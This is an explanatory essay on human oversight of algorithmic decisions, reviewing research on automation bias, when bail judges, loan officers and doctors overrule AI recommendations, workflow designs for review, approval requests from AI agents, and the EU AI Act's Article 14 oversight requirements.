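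The applicant is unlikely to know who that was, but she has a letter with the officer's name on it. If the bank disciplines the officer, it can tell the applicant that it has dealt with the person responsible, and it has less reason to find out how many other files wrongly include someone else's debt.

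## Do people overrule AI systems when they may?

The loan officer could have rejected the system's recommendation, but she clicked to confirm it. An employer who relies on her to catch the system's mistakes needs her to overrule it when it is wrong, and only then. Most people seem to find this hard. Some overrule often but at the wrong times, and others accept advice they could have checked.

### Why people like being able to intervene

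People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

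Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could replace half of the predictions with their own. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions and 70 per cent when they could. Allowing changes of up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles made no detectable difference to how many people chose it.

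People who could adjust the model made better predictions, but only because more of them used it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. In a third experiment, people who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model.

People can be satisfied with a system and use it without feeling responsible for its results. Someone may enjoy moving a forecast by two percentiles and still think that a bad forecast is the model's fault. The experiments also addressed people's refusal to use good algorithms, a problem that many employers no longer have. If a bank's officers already confirm almost everything the system recommends, letting them make small adjustments could make them like it more and question it less.

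A recent experiment compared this kind of control with checks by other people. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, had 181 people rate how well three fictional applicants suited a job. Participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and rated the applicant again. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to the advice:

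(final rating − first rating) ÷ (recommendation − first rating)

If someone first rates an applicant at 40, sees a recommendation of 80 and changes the rating to 50, they have moved 10 of the 40 points toward the recommendation, so its weight is 0.25.

| What participants experienced | Average weight of the advice |
|---|---|
| They received the AI system's recommendation | 0.06 |
| They set the system's priorities first | 0.30 |
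| A colleague used the system and gave them a recommendation | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague had checked the system's recommendation | 0.33 |

Only the group with the checked recommendation differed reliably from the first group. But 0.30 and 0.33 are almost the same, so a colleague's check may not persuade people any more than control does. The priorities people set had no effect on the recommendations, so their control was only apparent. The figures reported for the paper's main statistical test also imply a sample of 187 people instead of 181.

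The experiment did not test whether the advice made people's ratings more accurate. So if a bank tells its officers that a colleague has checked each recommendation, they might follow the system more closely without making better decisions.

### How often people overrule, and how often they are right

The most detailed evidence from real decisions is about American bail judges, who decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in one large city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as previous convictions to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. It recommended release or detention, and judges could overrule it for any reason.

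The judges overruled 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations: 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

It is harder to find out whether the judges were right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, including some whom the judge detained. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how those detained defendants would have behaved by looking at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They then compared the judge's 80 with the algorithm's 80, keeping the groups the same size so that a judge would not look worse just for releasing more people.

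Judges' decisions to overrule the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The better and worse judges overruled about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A bank therefore can't find its best officers by counting how often they disagree with the system. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for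 a serious violent crime while on release.

These results rest on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law required. A judge who deliberately released a mother so that she could look after her children might still be counted as mistaken. The researchers found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so such other aims are less likely to explain the whole pattern. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. With more time, they might have learned more that the algorithm had no information about.

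Research in other fields is mixed on whether people do better when they use their own judgment. Angelova and colleagues describe a study in which managers who often overruled a hiring algorithm hired worse employees, and another in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not suit them.

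### Wrong advice and correct advice

Overruling an AI system can correct a mistake or create one, and which happens more often depends heavily on how accurate the system is. Suppose a bank's system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 files. An officer overrules 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and only 4 per cent, or 38, of the 950 correct ones. She has missed 20 mistakes and created 38, so 58 decisions are wrong, compared with 50 if she had accepted every recommendation.

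*Unveiling the hidden layer*, published by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues in 2026, counted good and bad changes of mind separately. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. An AI system advised them, and the researchers had altered its data so that it was right only half the time. About half of them also saw an explanation of which features of the car had led to the recommendation, and none of them were told how well they were doing.

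Over the 12 tasks, people on average abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation once and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. They would have done slightly better without the system. Few real systems are wrong half the time, so the size of this loss matters less than the fact that people could not tell good advice from bad.

People who attributed more responsibility for the results to the AI system also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.32. We would expect this if people check less when they think the machine is responsible. But the researchers asked about responsibility after the tasks, so some people may have held the system responsible because they had just followed it. The researchers also asked about the system's responsibility, not the participants' own. Faas and colleagues' study of drone overseers showed that people's sense of their own responsibility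 can fall a long way while the responsibility they attribute to the system barely changes.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can backfire. People who found the system easier to understand thought it more competent and more responsible for the results, and people who held either belief more strongly tended to abandon more correct answers. But explanations made the system only somewhat easier to understand. Receiving one correlated at only 0.10 with holding the system responsible, and about as weakly with abandoning correct answers. With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives a bank little reason to withhold explanations from its officers, or to expect that explanations will help them catch mistakes.

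### Why people don't use the right to overrule

Advice affects people's judgement even when they are free to ignore it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, one group saw a model's prediction before making their own and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their predictions differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, because the model was better at the task than they were. The same influence would make it harder for a loan officer to notice that a refusal was wrong.

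Reminding people that they are responsible, as employers might do to counter automation bias, did not lead them to check more in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. The 93 participants, mostly students, chose five out of ten applicants for each of two jobs. In each task, the system had overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening the applicants' details. One group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the system's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Another group read that similar systems had made errors.

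The reminder apparently made people feel more responsible. When asked whether they had checked the system because they felt responsible, people who had read the reminder averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in a control group that had read neither message. People can therefore say that responsibility made them check even when they checked no more than others did.

In the first task, people who had read the warning about errors opened 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on the most detailed level, compared with 15. They also thought they had chosen better, although neither message reliably improved choices. All groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed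 modest effects.

Other experiments suggest that responsibility can make people check more. In flight simulations run by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Kupfer and colleagues review, people whom the researchers held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of what a reviewer would look at. Working in pairs did not help; crews of two made the same kind of error as people working alone.

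Careful people still need other information to check a recommendation against. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. The loan officer had only the system's summary, which included the stranger's debt.

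She could have opened the debt record, which takes time. But people who are short of time do not always agree with a system. The bail judges decided quickly and still overruled almost one recommendation in five. Time pressure may do as much harm by making people overrule a recommendation on a hunch as by making them confirm it without checking.

### When a recommendation provides cover

A loan officer may also follow a system's recommendation to refuse a loan when she is fairly sure it is wrong, because she is more likely to have to explain an approved loan that goes bad than a wrongful refusal.

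Suppose a mistake she makes by overruling the system would cause her five times as much trouble as one she makes by following it. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the system is wrong, the expected trouble is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, for overruling it and 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, for following it. To protect herself, she should follow the system, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. She would gain from overruling it only if she were more than 83 per cent sure it was wrong.

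A change of law in Kentucky offers some evidence that officials consider whether they have protection from blame. Judges there already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. The algorithm still calculated risk in the same way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

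The law increased decisions not to require money by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may be because the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30 to 40 per cent increase among defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk to the recommendation itself. As a further check, she looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these people's ratings, but decisions not to require money still rose by about 15 percentage points.

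Even so, judges often went against the recommendation. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that just before the law, judges released only 32 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A 50 per cent increase would bring this to about 48 per cent, so judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of these cases. Albright did not examine whether they were right to do so.

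She thinks the change happened because the new law let judges share the blame for a release with the legislature that had recommended it. When a released defendant commits a crime, people can see the mistake and blame the judge, but the mistake stays hidden when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. The same imbalance exists in lending, where a bank sees the loans that go bad but rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

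This explanation fits the results, but Albright measured judges' decisions, not their fear of blame. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted and felt that they ought to respect it. A recommendation in law has an authority that a bank's software lacks. Steffel and colleagues found that people want to pass difficult choices to someone with authority, which suggests that the software would protect people less from blame unless managers made it clear that they backed it.

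Elections put more pressure on judges to avoid visible mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. The judges may have wanted protection from blame or to look tough on crime. In either case, public scrutiny led them to follow the algorithm more often but not to use it better.

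### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A person who fears being wrong alone needs some idea of how others will react. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested such reactions in 2021 with about 2,000 American adults, who acted as jurors in an imaginary case. Each read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system, followed or rejected it, and harmed the patient. The AI system advised either the standard treatment or a nonstandard one.

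When the AI system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving the standard treatment. So doctors have a legal reason to accept standard advice, but less reason than one might think to reject unusual advice. In the first comparison, however, doctors who rejected the advice also gave an unusual treatment, so participants may have been reacting to the treatment as well as to the disagreement with the AI system.

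Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. The jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if he or she had disagreed with an AI system that flagged the abnormality than if he or she had not used AI. If the AI system had missed it too, they were not clearly less likely to hold the radiologist liable than if no AI had been used.

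This resembles Leib and colleagues' finding that evaluators punished selfish people more if those people had ignored advice to be generous. The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since a radiologist who receives a warning has a reason to look again. But jurors who hear about one missed tumour do not see the many false alarms that the radiologist was right to dismiss. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling jurors how often the system raised false alarms could reduce the system's effect on their verdict, although this was clear only in the brain bleed case.

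Neither experiment involved a real trial, with expert witnesses and jurors who discuss the case before deciding. The results still suggest that the loan officer has reason to fear being wrong alone. A radiologist who dismisses every alert would miss tumours, but one who follows every alert to avoid being sued would put healthy patients through unnecessary tests.

### Do oversight rules make faulty systems look safe?

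Ben Green argued in 2022 that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make their algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and made two main objections. First, research suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow wrong recommendations and overrule correct ones. Second, requiring a person to approve each decision makes a faulty system look safe, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise struggle to defend. When such a system fails, the employee who approved the decision can take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

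The bail judges' behavior supports Green's first objection, and the refused loan shows how the second could apply. The bank can truthfully tell a regulator that an officer reviews every refusal, and the regulator may then ask fewer questions about how the software matches debts to applicants.

Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that even critics of human oversight tend to focus on the person operating the system. Ji argues that it also matters whether the people affected by a decision can understand and question it. An officer could get much better at using the software, and the applicant would still have no way to find out about the stranger's debt.

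The best reply to Green is that his first objection depends on the conditions in which people work. The child-welfare hotline staff resisted wrong scores that nobody had warned them about, and about one bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm. Removing all of these people would also remove their corrections. A person can notice a fault that the designers never tested for, such as a change in a data supplier's records that attaches debts to the wrong applicants.

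This reply doesn't answer Green's second objection. A few good judges don't guarantee that the next agency's staff will be equally good, and a rule that only requires a person to be present doesn't distinguish people who oversee well from people who don't. Green would make agencies show that their form of oversight works before they use it. Angelova and colleagues' study suggests that such evidence can be collected, but they needed tens of thousands of cases, near-random assignment and a clear measure of a bad result. Many employers have none of these. For example, a bank that never lends to the people its system refuses can't tell from its repayment records whether its officers were right to let those refusals stand.

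## How should a workflow be designed so that people can disagree and answer for the result?

Few employers can test their staff's oversight as thoroughly as Angelova and colleagues tested bail judges, but any employer can change the conditions in which people review an AI system's recommendations. A bank, for example, decides what its loan officer sees first, how long she has for each file and what happens when she objects. Eight design measures look promising. Some have direct support from studies that compared people who worked with and without them. Support for the others is inferred from related research.

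*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 12 people who had graded student tests oversaw an AI system that did the grading, then sketched a better screen for overseeing it. The researchers interpreted the results with SMART, a theory of work design under which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Neither work tested whether a design helps people catch errors, so both are more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for choosing between designs.

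### Before the advice appears

The bank could have the officer record her own judgement before she sees the system's recommendation. The recommendation would then not influence her initial judgement, and any difference between the two would give her a reason to look at the case again.

Having people decide before they see an AI system's advice has some direct support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept the advice. Together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Because the result combines all three designs, it doesn't show the effect of deciding first alone.

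The main drawback is time, because an officer who judges a file independently has to do most of the work that the bank bought the system to avoid. Most participants in the grading workshops also began by marking each test themselves and comparing their mark with the system's. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, and all four groups concluded that the approach was inefficient. The bank should probably ask for a first judgement only on files where a mistake would do serious harm.

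Deciding first can also make decisions worse if the system is much better at the task than the person. Douer and Meyer's weakest judges would have done better by copying the system's light. The officer's judgement must be independent of the system. If she learned the job by reading its past recommendations, she may make the same mistakes even before she sees its advice.

She also needs enough time and information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant information is available, whether people notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. In the case of the stranger's debt, the bank's records would have to include the debtor's date of birth. The screen would have to make it obvious that this date differs from the applicant's, and the officer would have to know that the difference suggests a wrong match.

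The best evidence that access to information helps comes from the child-welfare hotline, where staff who could consult other records were less likely to follow wrong risk scores. This evidence is fairly direct because the scores were wrong in real cases, but nobody varied how much information staff had. The case for giving people more time rests on inference. More time would help the officer if she could use it to open the debt record, but not if she could only reread the system's summary. It would also mean fewer files per day, unless the bank hired more officers.

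### At the moment of decision

The officer needs at least two workable options. An option is workable if choosing it can change the result, which the bank can check in its own logs. If none of the files that officers returned to the queue in the past year ended in a different decision, the "return to queue" button is a pseudo-choice. The drone experiment directly supports offering at least two options, since people with only one available action felt much less responsible, but it does not suggest that more options make decisions more accurate.

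Letting the officer ask the applicant for evidence would also help. An officer who suspects a mistake but isn't sure could then act on her suspicion without reversing the decision. The bank would have to accept some delay and let some of the system's refusals be overturned.

It should also be easy and safe for the officer to disagree. Gaube and colleagues write that people need things such as authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that factors such as effort and damage to reputation can make intervening impractical. They also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If confirming takes one click and objecting requires a form and a manager's signature, an officer with a daily target will object only when she is very sure.

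How sure she has to be before she objects depends on how much more trouble a wrong objection would cause her than a wrong agreement. When a wrong objection caused five times as much trouble, the threshold was 83 per cent. If the bank reduces that to twice as much, the threshold falls to 67 per cent, and if both mistakes cause her the same trouble, it falls to 50 per cent.

The bank should make objecting about as easy as agreeing. This is an inference from the Kentucky bail law, which suggests that officials respond to how much blame a decision could bring them. But objecting shouldn't be easier than agreeing, because the law doesn't show that easier disagreement improves decisions, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made poor decisions when they overruled the algorithm.

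The buttons on the screen can also change what people think their job is. Two groups in Faas and colleagues' workshops left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. They wanted to avoid slipping back into grading. A bank likewise has to decide what an officer's job is before it designs her screen. An officer who decides each file needs a decision button on every file, while one who checks how well the system works needs a way to find and flag suspicious files.

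Whichever job she has, she could record a short reason naming the deciding fact, such as "debtor's date of birth matches". The bank should ask for a reason when she agrees as well as when she objects, because otherwise the extra work discourages disagreement. The framework's template for documenting oversight also includes a record of the reasons for each decision, for later audits.

Experiments on accountability indirectly support recording reasons, since people in them made better judgements when they expected to explain how they had reached them. Writing reasons for 120 files would take an hour at 30 seconds each. Officers may also start pasting in the same sentence every time, so someone has to check a few reasons against the files each month.

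### After the decision

People need to see that their disagreement has an effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can't see this. The researchers spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations between students and the assistant every week and commented on how the assistant had behaved.

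For the first two months, the tutors' comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. In a workshop after six weeks, seven of the eight tutors said they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give less away in its hints. They also added five features to the tutors' screen, including a filter for choosing conversations and an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments.

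Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and how they are doing at it. The eighth tutor's rating did not change. But in the second workshop, all eight still expressed doubt that their comments mattered. A single revision in three months was apparently not enough to convince them.

This study comes closest to testing a visible effect, but the support it provides is only inferred. It had no comparison group, all six changes came at once, and the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks. The researchers did not measure whether tutors felt more responsible for the assistant's mistakes or found more of them.

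Someone also has to decide which objections are right before they can have a visible effect. The tutors disagreed with one another about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having made opposite judgements about two conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can solve this, because somebody has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. If some loan officers object whenever the system counts a two-year-old missed payment and others never do, the credit department has to decide whether such payments should count. It can then tell each officer what happened to her objection and whether it led the bank to correct other files.

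The officer also needs feedback on outcomes to learn whether she was right. Without it, she can object for years and never learn that most of her objections were mistaken. The tutors valued the responses in their inbox and wanted them more often, but these responses were about their comments, not about how students fared. The support for feedback on outcomes is therefore also an inference.

To get this feedback on refusals, a bank could approve a small random share of the borderline applications it would otherwise refuse and track whether the borrowers repay, though some of these loans would go bad. A cheaper method is to have a second officer review a few closed files each month and say whether the evidence supported the decision.

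Finally, people should be held accountable only for what they have the authority to decide, which is the controllability principle applied to oversight. The officer answers for her check of the debt record, the manager for setting a pace of 20 seconds a file, and the head of the data team for how the software matches names to debts.

Besides naming the people, the bank needs to divide the work between them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and might each have left the checking to the other. Support for matching accountability to authority is inferred from surveys of managers and experiments on blame, none of which tested it with AI. The main burden of this approach falls on senior staff, who have to accept in writing that they answer for the budget, the pace and the choice of system.

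### A worked example with 120 benefit cases

Time spent on one of these measures can't be spent on the others. In an invented example, a benefits office has 120 cases and a caseworker has 360 minutes to review them. An AI system has made a recommendation in each case, and six of the recommendations are wrong.

Under Plan A, the caseworker spends three minutes on every case. She corrects two of the six errors but reverses one correct recommendation, which leaves five errors. Under Plan B, she spends ten minutes on each of 30 selected cases, which contain four of the six errors. She corrects three and again reverses one correct recommendation, which leaves four errors across all cases.

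| | Plan A | Plan B, good selection | Plan B, poor selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes for each | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| AI errors among them | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Errors corrected | 2 | 3 | 1.5 on average |
| Wrong reversals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors left | 5 | 4 | 5.5 on average |

Plan B loses its advantage if the selected cases contain only two errors. If the caseworker still corrects three-quarters of the errors she sees, she leaves 5.5 on average, which is worse than Plan A. Even if she corrects both, she only matches Plan A. If the 30 cases were chosen at random, she would see 1.5 errors on average and leave about 5.9, barely fewer than the six that would remain if she reviewed no cases.

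Selecting the right cases for review therefore helps more than having caseworkers work faster. Participants in the grading workshops suggested starting with the cases in which the AI system was least confident, as well as extreme results and students just below the pass mark. These are sensible choices, but a system can be confident and wrong. For example, if software attaches a stranger's debt to a claimant's file, that error won't lower its confidence in the resulting refusal. The office should therefore also select cases using information that the system did not use, such as a recent change of address or a complaint from the claimant.

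Plan B uses only 300 minutes. If the software sorts the cases automatically, the caseworker can spend the other 60 minutes on six cases drawn at random from the 90 she would otherwise not see. On a given day, she has about a 10 per cent chance of catching one of the two errors in those 90 cases. Over 20 working days with similar cases, her chance of catching at least one error is about 87 per cent. If she catches one, the office will know that its selection misses errors.

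The caseworker can't answer for cases she never saw, even if her name is on the letters. The manager who chose the selection rule and limited the review to 30 cases should explain any errors among the other 90, and the office should compensate the people affected. If the caseworker picks the cases herself, she should answer for whether she followed the selection rule, but not for how few cases she had time to read. The letters should also say whether a person has looked at the case, because a claimant who believes someone has already checked it may see no point in appealing.

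The office would also have to check which errors remain. Four wrong refusals that leave families without rent money are worse than five small overpayments, so Plan B can do more harm even when it leaves fewer errors.

### When AI agents keep asking for approval

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, can make far more decisions than a person can review. The main example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of them an hour.

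Suppose it asks her to approve 40 actions an hour for eight hours. At a minute each, the approvals take five hours and 20 minutes, and she might as well answer the messages herself. At five seconds each, they take only 27 minutes, but she can hardly have read what she approves.

Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while occasionally reviewing overall patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened. They propose that people do more of the oversight in advance. The group leader would write down the agent's rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she would read its logs and the reasons it gave, then revise the rules for the next round.

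For example, she might let the agent schedule meetings by itself, forbid it to share unpublished results, and require it to ask before it answers a journalist. This resembles Plan B, except that her conditions determine which decisions reach her, and it has the same weakness. The agent might refuse the same student a meeting five times in a month, each time for a sensible reason. A rule that counts refusals per person would catch this, but she would have to think of the rule beforehand or notice the pattern in the logs.

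The measures for loan officers also apply to the remaining approval requests. If pressing "deny" makes the agent abandon the whole task, the user has a strong reason to press "allow". She needs a way to change the proposed action, and enough context to see what will happen if she approves it. It would make sense to save most requests for actions she can't undo, such as sending confidential data outside the group, and to let the agent take reversible steps without asking.

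Baum and colleagues think the group leader must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They mean that she owes the people affected an explanation, not that she deserves blame. They also distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, complying with them and inspecting the results. If the agent breaks a clear rule, for instance, its developer may have more to explain than she does.

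Their argument fits someone who sets up her own agent better than an employee who has to use one her employer configured. If the IT department writes the rules and the employee only receives the requests, the department should answer for the rules because it had the chance to take precautions. The employee should answer for how she handles the requests she has time to read. The argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how well people can write such rules in practice.

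### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require human oversight for many of these systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

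The system must enable overseers to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum work is exempt from this two-person check if the check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

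The article therefore requires a workable alternative to the system's recommendation and some of the information needed to choose it. It sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that overseers must catch. It also doesn't require that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the advice, receive feedback on outcomes, or have protection if they overrule the system and turn out to be wrong. It does require that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may achieve little. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, a warning about errors made people check more without reliably improving their choices.

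A bank could give its officers a working "reject" button and 20 seconds per file and claim to have complied. Whether regulators and courts accepted that claim would depend on how they interpret "effectively". Article 26 of the act helps a little by requiring organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Gaube and colleagues point out that such requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. Article 14 also does not settle who must answer to the applicant when an overseer misses a mistake.

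The obligations do not apply yet. Those for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Banks have until then to find out whether their officers can catch mistakes. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives a date of 2 August 2028.

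### When full automation is better

If a bank finds that they can't, and it won't pay for better conditions, removing the officer from the process may do less harm than having her continue to sign off. Faas and colleagues draw on a distinction between a person whose approval is one step in producing a decision and a person outside the process who can correct it. Routine approval provides no oversight, so little is lost by dropping it.

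Suppose the caseworker in the invented benefits office has 20 seconds for each of the 120 cases. If she corrects one error and wrongly reverses one correct decision, six errors remain, as many as without her review. The review has taken 40 minutes of her time, and the office has gained only a name to put on the letters. Without the review, the office would have to tell claimants that a machine made the decision, that the office is responsible for it, and how they can challenge it. It could use the 40 minutes to deal with their appeals.

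Full automation is easiest to defend when the office knows how often the system is wrong, the caseworker has no information that the system lacks, and people can get a mistake corrected before it does lasting damage. A senior manager with the power to switch the system off should answer for the results. If the office isn't willing to name one, it probably shouldn't hold a caseworker responsible instead.

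Appeals won't catch every mistake, because many people won't appeal and some won't know that anything went wrong. The office would still have to check a random sample of decisions. It would also need staff who can judge a claim without the system, and Gaube and colleagues warn that people lose such skills when they stop practising them. If the office automates every decision and its last experienced caseworker leaves, nobody there will be able to hear appeals.

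The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Adding a nominal reviewer may not avoid this restriction. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

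The bank could let the system approve small loans by itself, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the bank money, although it can also leave a borrower with debts she can't repay. The officers could then spend their time on refusals, because a three-week appeal may come too late for someone about to buy a flat.
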